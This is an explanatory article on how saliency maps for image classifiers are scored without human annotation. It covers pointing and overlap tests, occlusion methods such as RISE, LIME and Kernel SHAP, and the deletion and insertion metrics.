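# Evaluating saliency explanations without human annotation: insertion, deletion and highest-impact-segment metrics

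## What is a saliency explanation, and why score it without human labels?

A saliency explanation shows which parts of an image a computer-vision model relied on for one of its outputs. It is usually a heatmap over the image, with the strongest colours on the pixels that mattered most. People use these maps to debug classifiers, look for accidental patterns in training data and decide whether to trust a prediction. All of these uses depend on the map correctly showing what the model relied on, but a map can look sensible and still be wrong. Researchers can check a map against human labels, which are regions that people have drawn by hand. They can also check it without human labels by altering the image and recording how the model's output changes.

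### Classifiers, target scores and maps

An image classifier is a function from pixels to class scores. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, write it as

$$f: \mathbb{R}^{ch \times h \times w} \to \mathbb{R}^{C}$$

where *ch* is the number of colour channels, *h* and *w* are the height and width of the image, and *C* is the number of classes. The raw outputs go by the name of logits, and a final step called the softmax usually turns them into probabilities. A saliency explanation deals with just one of the *C* numbers, the target score $f_c(x)$ for image *x* and class *c*. Most often *c* is the class that the model predicted for the intact image.

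A saliency map is an *h* × *w* array that gives every pixel a number for its importance to the target score. Each map is specific to one model, one image and one class. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) shows a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50, a widely used neural network, also detects a cow. The paper's method, also called RISE, builds a map by randomly masking the image many times. It traces the "cow" score to the one black sheep in the flock.

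Most of the metrics use only the order of the values in a saliency map, so for scoring purposes the map can usually be treated as a ranking of pixels from most to least important. The ranking can also be over segments, which are connected groups of pixels treated as one unit, such as grid cells or superpixels (small patches of similar colour that an algorithm finds). Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, give each segment the mean importance of its pixels. They also distinguish a pixel's importance to a particular model from the information it carries about the class, since a model may ignore informative pixels or rely on pixels that carry no real information.

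The methods that produce maps fall into three families:

- Gradient-based methods take the derivative of the target score with respect to each pixel, so that a pixel ranks high if a tiny change to it would move the score a lot.
- Class-activation methods, such as CAM and Grad-CAM, add up the feature maps of a late layer of the network with weights specific to the class, and stretch the coarse result over the image.
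- Perturbation-based methods, RISE among them, hide parts of the image and record how the target score responds.

These methods often disagree. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, since the methods define importance differently, but anyone who wants to use a map still has to choose one.

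### Scoring a map against human annotation

The best-known test of this kind is the pointing game, which Jianming Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). The experimenter picks an object category that the dataset's labels list for the image, computes the map for that category and finds the single highest pixel. If the pixel lies on any annotated object of that category, it is a hit. Otherwise it is a miss. For each category,

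$$\text{Acc} = \frac{\#\text{Hits}}{\#\text{Hits} + \#\text{Misses}}$$

and the reported figure is the average over categories. Zhang and colleagues used hand-drawn boxes for VOC07, a standard set of everyday photographs, and object outlines for the larger and more crowded COCO. They also widened every region by 15 pixels, because CAM's maps were only 7 cells across on the short side and could hardly be expected to point more precisely than that.

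Petsiuk and colleagues ran the same game on RISE. With ResNet50 on VOC07, they report 90.60% for CAM and 88.94% (± 0.61 over three runs) for RISE, so the top pixel landed on the right kind of object about nine times in ten for both methods. On COCO, CAM scored 58.4% and RISE scored 55.58%.

The 90% should be compared with a control from Zhang and colleagues that ignores the model and always points at the centre of the image. It scored 69.5% on VOC07 and 27.7% on COCO, so a good part of any VOC07 score reflects people's habit of centring what they photograph. Scores also depend on how ties are handled. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that Quantus, a software library of explanation metrics, counts a hit when any of the pixels tied for first place lies in the object. Methods that work on superpixels give every pixel in a patch the same value, so hundreds or thousands can tie for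 first place. Drawing one of the tied pixels at random instead removed most of the advantage of two such methods, LIME and KernelSHAP.

Other tests use more of the map than its peak. The energy-based pointing game, which *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) describes, measures the share of the total saliency that falls inside the box. Overlap tests go further and turn the map into a region: discard everything below a threshold, draw the tightest box *B* around what remains, and compare it with the annotated box *G* by intersection over union,

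$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap G|}{|B \cup G|}$$

An IoU of at least 0.5 commonly counts as a success. The same formula works for object masks.

Pointing and overlap tests can rank two methods in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues tested a plain version of their method and a "contrastive" version, which subtracts whatever also counts as evidence against the class. On one network, the contrastive version pointed better (85.1% against 79.3% on VOC07) but failed the box test on 57.0% of ImageNet images, against 38.7% for the plain version. The datasets differ, so the comparison is not clean, but a likely reason is that the contrastive maps picked out a small, informative part of each object, which is enough for pointing but not for drawing a box around the whole object. Li and colleagues remark that a good saliency map need not cover the entire object, since the model may have needed only a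 few patches of it.

All of these tests need someone to draw the regions, which is tedious for ordinary photographs and takes a specialist in medicine. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, uses a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, of which 880 (under 1%) have boxes. A single radiologist drew each box. Qiu also ran a stricter variant of the centre-pointing control, keeping the size of each box derived from a saliency map but moving it elsewhere. CAM and Grad-CAM beat the best of these displaced boxes on only two to four of seven findings. For an eighth finding, an enlarged heart, a box in a fixed position met the loosest overlap threshold every time under CAM, probably because the heart's position varies little between X-rays.

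### Agreement with people and agreement with the model

Human annotation is expensive, but the larger objection is that annotators mark where they see the object, while a saliency explanation is meant to show what the model used.

Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car driving on a road. Suppose a classifier has learned that roads usually come with cars, and labels the image "car" largely because of the road. A correct map of that classifier would highlight the road. But the annotated box surrounds the car, so the correct map would score a miss, while a map that highlighted the car without reflecting the classifier at all would score a hit.

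The usual defence of the pointing game assumes that a well-trained model bases its predictions on the object itself, an assumption Li and colleagues state openly. Where it holds, the pointing game is a reasonable test, as Petsiuk and colleagues accept. But people often want a saliency map because they do not know whether it holds. *ShapBPT* (2026) notes that a model may classify an object from partial details or weak correlations. A low score can therefore mean either that the map is bad or that the model relies on an unexpected part of the image, and the score alone cannot show which. One of the failures Zhang and colleagues report is a map for "sink" that peaks on the faucet, which they attribute to faucets and sinks so often appearing together. If the network did treat the faucet as evidence of a sink, the pointing game penalised an accurate map.

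Explanations of mistaken predictions are even harder to score with human labels. The pointing game takes its categories from the dataset's labels, regardless of what the model predicted. If a model predicts "cow" for a photograph of sheep, an engineer would want to know why, but the photograph contains no cow for an annotator to draw a box around.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. They write about language models, but their definitions apply directly to saliency explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's output depended on, whether or not people find it sensible. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either one without the other, and they suggest that plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination. In their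 example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that does not describe the model's reasoning. They conclude that a test of faithfulness should involve neither human judgement of the explanation nor human-provided labels. If people understood the model well enough to judge the explanation, they would not need it.

Looking at the map does not help much either. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, repeats a warning from earlier work that saliency maps can closely resemble the output of an edge detector. That output does not depend on the classifier at all, but it looks like an explanation because it traces the outline of the object.

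Some papers do not distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. *SL-CBM* (2026) calls overlap with object masks "locality faithfulness", and Sarpong and Commey list conflating the two concepts as the main limitation of both the pointing game and IoU. By contrast, *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) measures plausibility as similarity to human attention maps and tests faithfulness separately by altering the image.

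*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) gives some direct evidence that saliency maps can agree better with radiologists without a clear gain in faithfulness. It compares two versions of a brain-tumour classifier trained on MRI scans, one in the ordinary way and one with an added objective that pushes its Grad-CAM maps to stay consistent when the scan is flipped or cropped. The added objective raised pointing accuracy from 27.24% to 36.02%, and the share of saliency inside the tumour from 11.17% to 18.01%. Of three label-free faithfulness metrics, one improved slightly, one worsened slightly and one did not change. These small changes are within the spread between folds of the data, and the study used a single dataset and a single random seed, so it does not show that the maps became less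 faithful.

Qiu's result is sharper, partly because the cause is known. Qiu multiplied each CAM map by a second map, taken from a separate network, that marks anything unusual in the X-ray. The combined map matched the radiologists' boxes more often at loose overlap thresholds. Qiu then hid each cell of a 16 × 16 grid in turn, recorded the change in the class score, and correlated those changes with the maps. On one network the combined map managed a rank correlation of 0.154, against 0.223 for plain CAM, and it came last on the other two networks as well. This is what one would expect, since half of the combined map comes from a network that the classifier never consulted. (0.223 is not a high correlation either. The more faithful map was still a weak match.)

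### If a region mattered, removing it should change the output

Qiu's grid test is an instance of the principle behind all the label-free metrics. If a region mattered to the target score, then removing it should change that score, and if it did not matter, removing it should change little. For a region *S*, write $x_{\setminus S}$ for the image with *S* hidden. The effect of the region is

$$\Delta_S = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\setminus S})$$

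and a faithful map should rank regions with a large effect above regions with a small one. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) sets the standard higher, asking that a map identify every region that substantially influences the output and no others.

We can settle the car example this way without any boxes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier gives "car" a probability of 0.90, which drops to 0.30 when we hide the road but only to 0.85 when we hide the car. Then a map that ranks the road first is the more faithful one, even if it looks odd. The deletion and insertion metrics of Petsiuk and colleagues extend this idea to a whole ranking by removing or restoring pixels step by step in the map's order.

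Tests based on this principle assume that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other, which Jacovi and Goldberg describe without endorsing. Removing a pixel from an image also means putting something in its place, and the model will respond to the replacement as well.

It is hard to judge how much these assumptions matter because, as Gevaert and colleagues note, no "perfect" importance scores exist to compare a map with. An engineer can read every weight in a network, but the weights do not directly show which image regions decided a given prediction. Researchers can build artificial datasets in which they control what the model has to use, for instance by pasting objects into unrelated scenes. But for an ordinary classifier and photograph, they have to use what *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls proxies, each of which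 rests on different assumptions and may capture a different aspect of faithfulness.

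## How does an occlusion pipeline such as RISE produce a saliency map?

An occlusion pipeline is the procedure behind perturbation-based methods such as RISE. It needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any classifier, including one that an engineer can query but not open up. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, split the work into five stages:

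1. Segment: divide the image into regions, such as grid cells or superpixels.
2. Sample: choose which regions to hide in each altered copy.
3. Perturb: hide those regions, usually by painting over them with a single colour.
4. Predict: run the model on every copy and record the target score.
5. Attribute: turn the recorded scores into one number per region or per pixel.

Papers usually present all five choices as one method under one name, so when one method beats another, it is hard to tell which choice caused the improvement.

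### A grey square sliding over the image

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether an image classifier had located the object or was just using its surroundings. They moved a grey square over the photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Plotting these probabilities by position gives a map in which low values mark the parts that mattered. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the square covered the face but not the ball, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responded to the text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

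The segments here are overlapping squares. As *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes, the square moves in fixed steps from left to right and top to bottom. Each altered copy of the image hides one square, whose attribution is the resulting drop $\Delta_S$ in the target score. Petsiuk and colleagues used a sliding window as a baseline for RISE, with a 64 × 64 square and a step of 8 pixels. On a 224 × 224 image, that makes 21 positions in each direction, or 441 runs of the model.

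Hiding one region at a time can miss redundant evidence. Suppose a classifier gives "car" a score of 0.9 if at least one of two wheels is visible, and 0.1 if neither is. Hiding one wheel leaves the score at 0.9, so the sliding window rates both wheels as unimportant. A pipeline has to hide regions in combination to detect such evidence.

### How RISE works

RISE hides about half of the image at once, at random, and repeats this thousands of times. Write *M* for a random mask, an array with 1 where the image stays visible and 0 where it does not, and $x \odot M$ for the image multiplied by the mask pixel by pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel λ as

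$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_M\left[f_c(x \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\right]$$

A pixel's saliency is the average target score over the masks that keep it visible. If the model relies on the pixel, the score tends to be higher when the pixel is visible.

To compute this average, one needs the probability of each mask *m* given that it keeps λ. That probability is zero if *m* hides λ, and otherwise it is the ordinary probability of *m* divided by the probability that a random mask keeps λ. Since a mask value is either 0 or 1, the probability of keeping λ equals the expected mask value $\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]$. So

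$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]} \sum_m f_c(x \odot m)\, m(\lambda)\, P[M = m]$$

There are far too many masks to sum over, so RISE draws *N* of them at random and uses the Monte Carlo estimate

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N \cdot \mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_c(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

In words: multiply each mask by the score that the model gave to the masked image, add up the results, and divide.

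Dividing by the expected mask corrects for how often each pixel stays visible, as *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) explains. Without this correction, a scheme that kept the centre of the image visible more often than the corners would make the centre look important for that reason alone. In standard RISE every pixel has the same chance of staying visible, so the division rescales the whole map without changing the ranking of pixels. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) omits the division from its formula, which does not affect metrics that use only the ranking.

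RISE does handle the two wheels. Suppose the image also has a patch of sky that the classifier ignores, and each mask keeps each of the three regions with probability 0.5. The score is 0.9 when at least one wheel is visible and 0.1 when neither is, so both wheels get 0.9. The sky gets the average over all combinations of wheels, which is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.7. The wheels correctly rank above the sky, but the sky still gets a large value despite being irrelevant, so a RISE value means little unless it is compared with the rest of the map.

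### How RISE makes its masks

For a 224 × 224 image, RISE makes each mask in three steps:

1. Draw a 7 × 7 grid and set each cell to 1 with probability 0.5, otherwise to 0.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 × 256 by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between cells gradually. Each cell becomes about 32 pixels wide.
3. Cut out a 224 × 224 window, shifted by a random number of pixels (up to 32) in each direction.

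The shift varies where the cell boundaries fall. These classifiers first subtract an average colour from their input, so multiplying a region by zero does not necessarily turn it black. Pihlgren and Främling point out that zero then represents the mean colour of the ImageNet training images.

Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons for not masking each pixel independently. Scattered changes to individual pixels can act like an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change greatly alters the model's output. Independent masking would also allow $2^{50176}$ masks, and a larger space needs more samples for a good estimate. A 7 × 7 grid still allows $2^{49}$ masks (about 563 trillion), but with only 49 on-off choices to learn about. Interpolation also avoids sharp edges in the masked image, which a classifier might react to, and makes the final map smooth.

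Smoothing the masks has a minor theoretical drawback, because the derivation above assumes masks of zeros and ones, while an interpolated mask also takes values in between. The formula then weights each score by how visible the pixel was, which only approximates the original definition.

RISE is computationally heavy because every mask needs its own run of the model. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for the network VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, numbers they chose by experiment. They acknowledge this drawback, and also that the maps are sometimes noisy, especially when the objects in a picture differ in size. In the failures they show, RISE finds the important region but leaves speckle in the background, partly because even thousands of masks are a small sample.

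*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for microscope images of tissue, still says RISE needs thousands of masks, and recommends that researchers report their number, size and stride. This is good advice because RISE settings vary between papers. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing* uses an 8 × 8 grid and 4,000 masks, while *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a 6 × 6 grid and 6,000 masks, and switches each cell on with probability 0.1. A typical mask therefore shows about 4 of 36 cells in the 2025 paper, compared with about 24 of 49 in original RISE. Sparser masks should favour regions that are almost enough for a prediction by themselves over regions that only help in combination with others.

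### A worked example with two cells

Take an image with only two cells, so that we can try every mask. Suppose the target scores are:

| Visible cells | Target score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Cell 1 only | 0.7 |
| Cell 2 only | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.9 |

RISE gives each cell the average score of the masks that keep it. For example, cell 1 gets (0.7 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.80 and cell 2 gets (0.2 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.55, so cell 1 ranks first.

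Prediction difference analysis, which Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko introduced in 2008, rates a region by taking the intact image's score and subtracting the average score when that region is hidden. Cell 1 gets 0.9 − (0.1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.75 and cell 2 gets 0.9 − (0.1 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.50, so cell 1 still ranks higher.

The two rules differ only by a constant (0.05 here) when the calculation includes every mask once. Each cell is then visible in half of the masks and missing from the other half, so its mean score when visible and its mean score when missing add up to twice the overall mean, which is the same for all cells. A cell with a high "visible" average therefore has a low "missing" average. Pihlgren and Främling note this equivalence. It can break down with a limited sample of masks, because some cells will happen to be visible more often than others, or alongside cells that raise the score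 more.

The original prediction difference analysis removed one feature at a time, and Pihlgren and Främling generalised it by averaging over several masks. Earlier, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) had adapted the original to images in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* by sliding a small patch over the picture and measuring the change in the log-odds of the class. They filled the patch with samples from a statistical model of the surrounding pixels, whereas Zeiler and Fergus had used grey. Each pixel's value was the average change over all the patches that covered it. They found that 10 × 10 pixel patches gave a good compromise between sharp and smooth maps. Even with a GPU, one image took 20 minutes on AlexNet, 30 on GoogLeNet and 70 on VGG.

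### LIME and Kernel SHAP

LIME and Kernel SHAP fit a simple model to the masks and scores. Write $z_s = 1$ if region *s* is visible and 0 if it is not. Both methods look for the additive model

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_s \phi_s z_s$$

that best predicts the recorded scores, and use the weight $\phi_s$ as the importance of region *s*. The difference is in how much each masked copy counts towards the fit.

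In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, which gives more weight to copies that resemble the intact image. The weight is $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where *D* is the distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls off. For images, LIME hides superpixels and keeps only the *K* most useful ones (10 in their example) so that the explanation stays short. Explaining one prediction of the Inception network took about ten minutes at the time. They also note that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of superpixels can explain the prediction, because the sepia tone is everywhere.

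Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, regard LIME's weights as a matter of guesswork and derive different ones. With *d* regions in total, Kernel SHAP gives a mask that keeps |*z*| of them the weight

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

This weighting strongly favours masks that keep almost none or almost all of the regions. With 49 regions, the 49 masks that keep exactly one region have a total weight of 1, while the roughly 63 trillion masks that keep 24 regions have a total weight of only 0.08. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty mask and the full mask, so, as Sarpong and Commey explain, Kernel SHAP treats these two as constraints that the fitted model must satisfy exactly.

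Lundberg and Lee prove that, over all masks, these weights give the Shapley values, a game-theory method of dividing credit. A region's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the score when revealed, averaged over all orders of revealing the regions. Cell 1 adds 0.6 if revealed first (from 0.1 to 0.7) and 0.7 if revealed second (from 0.2 to 0.9), so its Shapley value is 0.65. Cell 2's is 0.15. The two sum to 0.80, the difference between the scores of the intact and empty images, whereas RISE's values are not guaranteed to sum to this difference.

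Here is how the rules compare on the same four scores:

| Rule | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| RISE: mean score with the cell visible | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Prediction difference: intact score minus mean score with the cell hidden | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Sliding window: intact score minus score with only this cell hidden | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| LIME with equal weights and no limit on regions | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.65 | 0.15 |

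All five rank cell 1 first. LIME and Kernel SHAP give the same values only because there are two cells, and with more cells their values can differ.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that LIME's regression, without its penalty for using many regions, can reproduce several of the other rules if its weights are changed. Counting only the intact image and the copies with one region hidden gives single-region removal. Kernel SHAP's weights give the Shapley value. Equal weights give the Banzhaf value, another quantity from game theory, which is the mean score with a region visible minus the mean score with it hidden. RISE uses only the mean score with the region visible.

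Covert and colleagues argue for the Shapley value because it accounts for interactions between regions and distributes the whole score among them. In principle, the Shapley value, RISE and LIME all require the model's score for all $2^d$ combinations of *d* regions, so in practice they rely on sampling. Removing regions one at a time requires only *d* altered copies, plus the intact image.

### Which stage affects the result most?

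Pihlgren and Främling tested how much the choice of rule matters by separating the five stages and recombining them. They evaluated more than 300 pipelines on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, with three networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50), which took close to a billion model runs. They rated the maps with Symmetric Relevance Gain, which needs no labels. It is the average target score when the least important parts of the image are removed first, minus the average when the most important parts are removed first. Higher scores are better, and the figures below are percentages.

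The first comparison is about sampling. Each number is an average over all pipelines with that combination of settings. "SHAP" refers only to Kernel SHAP's attribution rule.

| Masks | Copies per image | Prediction difference | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One region hidden | up to 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Random | 50 | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| Random | 400 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
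| Random | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |

With thousands of random masks, the best and worst rules score only 1.8 points apart, while going from 50 random masks to thousands raises the score of RISE's rule by 9.6 points. How the masks are chosen also matters a lot. Pihlgren and Främling tried a scheme similar to Kernel SHAP's default, which starts with masks that hide almost nothing or almost everything. With thousands of masks, it lowered the score of RISE's rule from 25.6 to 17.8, and even that of SHAP's own rule from 24.0 to 18.8.

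The results with 50 random masks are a clear exception, with LIME and SHAP scoring 6.8 and the other two rules 16.0. This is probably because the additive model has about 50 unknowns (49 region weights and a constant), so 50 copies barely determine them and the fit is unstable. RISE and prediction difference analysis only take averages, which degrade more gradually as the number of masks falls. The choice of rule therefore matters when only a few dozen runs are possible.

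The second comparison concerns the regions. The grid had 7 × 7 cells. The alternative was SLIC, a superpixel algorithm, which they started from 49 centres to keep the number of regions similar. They also compared giving every pixel in a region the same value with a per-pixel version, which reuses the smooth masks. If $w_s$ is the importance of region *s* and $M_s(p)$ is how strongly its mask covers pixel *p*, the pixel gets

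$$w_p = \frac{\sum_s w_s\, M_s(p)}{\sum_s M_s(p)}$$

A pixel in the middle of a region then takes nearly all of its value from that region, while one near a border takes a blend of values from the neighbouring regions. RISE's original interpolation works only on grids, so Pihlgren and Främling smoothed the masks with a Gaussian blur, which works for regions of any shape and scored about the same as interpolation on the grid.

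| Regions | Values assigned per | Prediction difference | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | region | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Grid | pixel | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC | region | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC | pixel | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

Within a row, changing the rule moves the score by at most 1.3 points. Replacing the grid with superpixels, with one value per region, adds 2.2 to 2.9 points, and using per-pixel values on the grid adds 1.6 to 2.1. These gains overlap, so per-pixel values add only 0.5 to 0.8 points once the regions are superpixels, less than the difference between the best and worst rules. The title's claim about segmentation and smoothing therefore holds for each separately, but not for adding smoothing to a pipeline that already uses superpixels.

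These results make comparisons between named methods harder to interpret. When Petsiuk and colleagues reported better deletion and insertion scores for RISE than for LIME, they gave LIME 1,000 samples and RISE 4,000 or 8,000, and the two methods also used different regions. The comparison shows that RISE as a whole scored better than LIME as a whole, but not that averaging scores, as RISE does, is a better rule than fitting a linear model, as LIME does.

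Pihlgren and Främling list several caveats. They left out RISE's random shift of the masks because the other rules cannot use it, so they did not test the original RISE exactly. They used 1,000 of the 50,000 validation images, although a limited check on the full set found no statistically significant difference. The score is a proxy for a map's usefulness to people, and nobody knows how good a proxy it is. The score is computed by hiding pixels much as the pipelines do, which could favour some maps. All three networks are convolutional classifiers of everyday photographs, so the ranking of the stages might not hold for other models or images.

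The ranking of the segmentations seems to depend on the images. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used LIME to explain a classifier of scanned pages, changing only the regions. Quickshift, LIME's default superpixel algorithm according to *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), gave an insertion score of 0.080. Boxes around the printed text, taken from character-recognition software, gave 0.764. The boxes also made LIME more repeatable, raising the rank correlation between runs with different random masks from 0.43 to 0.93. A 4 × 4 grid scored 0.589 on insertion against 0.374 for SLIC, the reverse of the order that Pihlgren and Främling found on photographs, although SLIC was still better on deletion.

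The size of these differences should be treated with caution. When Telnoff and colleagues kept the text boxes and added the rest of the page as one more region, the insertion score fell from 0.764 to 0.179. LIME painted hidden regions black, and blacking out the whole background changes a page drastically, so the treatment of the background may account for much of the gap. But they also report a benefit of text boxes that does not depend on the insertion score. The classifier relied partly on identification codes printed on the pages, a known flaw of the dataset, and the text boxes made this visible where superpixels often obscured it.

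## How are the deletion and insertion scores computed?

Each score is the area under a curve that plots the target score after each change to the image. For the deletion score, one removes pixels in the map's order, most important first. For the insertion score, one starts from an emptied or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. A good map should make the deletion curve fall quickly and the insertion curve rise quickly, so a low deletion score and a high insertion score are better. Petsiuk and colleagues gave the metrics this form in 2018, but researchers had been testing maps by removing pixels since 2015.

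### Flipping the pixels of handwritten digits

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The method passes a network's output score backwards through its layers until every pixel has a positive or negative share of it. They checked these shares on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. White pixels had the value −1 and black pixels 1, so multiplying a pixel by −1 switched it between white and black.

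They flipped pixels in 1,011 images of threes and 983 images of fours. When they started with the pixels that had the highest positive shares, the average score for the correct digit fell sharply. When they started with the pixels whose shares were closest to zero, it fell very slowly. The comparison is needed because flipping enough pixels would ruin any digit, so we can learn little about the map from a fall alone.

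Some of the highest-ranking pixels were blank. A three differs from an eight partly in the empty space on its left, and flipping those blank pixels turned threes into eights. Bach and colleagues therefore did not score their maps against outlines of the digits, which would have counted the blank pixels as mistakes.

Flipping works on MNIST because nearly every pixel is close to black or white. Photographs need another method, and Bach and colleagues already saw that no single replacement suits every picture. For example, a grey box hides a flower well, but not a grey road or the fur of a koala.

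### Region perturbation

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs. They divided each image into blocks of 9 × 9 pixels, ranked the blocks by the map, and overwrote them one after another with random values, most important first. Their score is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

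$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f_c(x^{(0)}) - f_c(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the intact image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image with *k* blocks removed, *L* is the total number of blocks removed, and the angle brackets denote an average over images. Each term is the drop in the target score after *k* removals, so the AOPC is the average drop, and higher is better. For a single image, the AOPC equals the starting score minus the average height of the curve, so a large area over the curve means the same thing as a small area under it.

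Samek and colleagues removed the first 100 blocks, which make up 15.7% of the image. They used 5,040 images from each of three datasets and repeated the process ten times to even out the random values. As a control, they also removed blocks in random order. LRP did best on all three datasets. Some of them had also developed LRP, but the group argues that the test does not depend on the principle behind LRP.

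The random order was a useful control. Sensitivity maps, which rank pixels by gradient size, did worse than random on SUN397, a set of scene photographs. With the same classifier, they did better than random, at least at first, on images from MIT Places, the dataset the classifier was trained on.

### The deletion game

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, used removal to create maps as well as to test them. In their "deletion game", the aim is to find the smallest deletion that makes the target score collapse. A mask *m* gives each pixel a value between 1 (keep) and 0 (delete), and the best mask is

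$$m^* = \underset{m}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \lambda \|\mathbf{1} - m\|_1 + f_c(\Phi(x; m))$$

The first term measures how much of the image the mask deletes, the second is the target score after the deletion, and λ sets the trade-off between them. The operator Φ replaces deleted pixels with a constant colour, noise or a blur. In the matching "preservation game", the goal is to find the smallest part of the image that keeps the score high by itself. Without further constraints, the search tends to find odd patterns that happen to disrupt the network's output, so Fong and Vedaldi kept their masks coarse and smooth.

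An earlier test, designed to compare one method's masks with other methods' maps, works on any map. It draws boxes from each map at a series of thresholds, as the overlap tests do, then blurs the image inside each box and records the target score. The best method is the one that needs the smallest box to suppress the score by a given amount (80%, 90%, 95% or 99%). *REVEX* (2024), a framework for explaining video classifiers, uses the later deletion and insertion scores instead because they summarise the whole curve and need no such target. It evaluated 2,700 explanations with them.

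### The two algorithms

The deletion algorithm of Petsiuk and colleagues takes a model, an image, a saliency map and a step size *N*:

1. Run the model on the intact image and record the target score $h_0$.
2. Set the *N* most important remaining pixels to zero.
3. Run the model on the altered image and record the next score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every pixel is zero.
5. Plot the scores against the fraction of pixels removed and take the area under the curve.

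The insertion algorithm runs the other way:

1. Make a blurred copy of the image and record its target score $h_0$.
2. Replace the next *N* most important pixels of the copy with the original pixels.
3. Run the model on the copy and record the next score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the copy matches the original.
5. Take the area under the curve, as before.

(The published pseudocode for insertion scores the intact image in step 1. This is evidently a slip, since the curve has to start from the blurred copy.)

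If there are *n* steps, the trapezoid rule gives the area as

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{h_{i-1} + h_i}{2}$$

When the target score is a probability, the result lies between 0 and 1. Petsiuk and colleagues' algorithm does not specify a value for *N*, the number of pixels changed at each step. *POLY-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) changed 224 pixels at a time, so a 224 × 224 image took 224 steps and each curve required 225 runs of the model. Changing one pixel at a time would require more than 50,000 runs.

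Petsiuk and colleagues use different replacement values for the two metrics. For insertion, they start from a blurred canvas because pixels added to a plain one can create false evidence. For example, if the first pixels to appear happen to form an oval, the classifier may confidently classify the image as a balloon. Blurring makes this less likely because the restored regions have less sharp edges against the canvas. Petsiuk and colleagues add that blurring gives every method a higher insertion score, but this is a weak reason to prefer it, since the scores need to separate good maps from bad ones.

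For deletion, they found that blurring removes too little information, because a good classifier can usually make up for a small blurred patch by using the surrounding image and the coarse information that survives the blur. They therefore set removed pixels to a constant, which removes more information but creates the sharp edges they wanted to avoid in insertion. A drop in the score may then reflect lost evidence or a strange-looking image.

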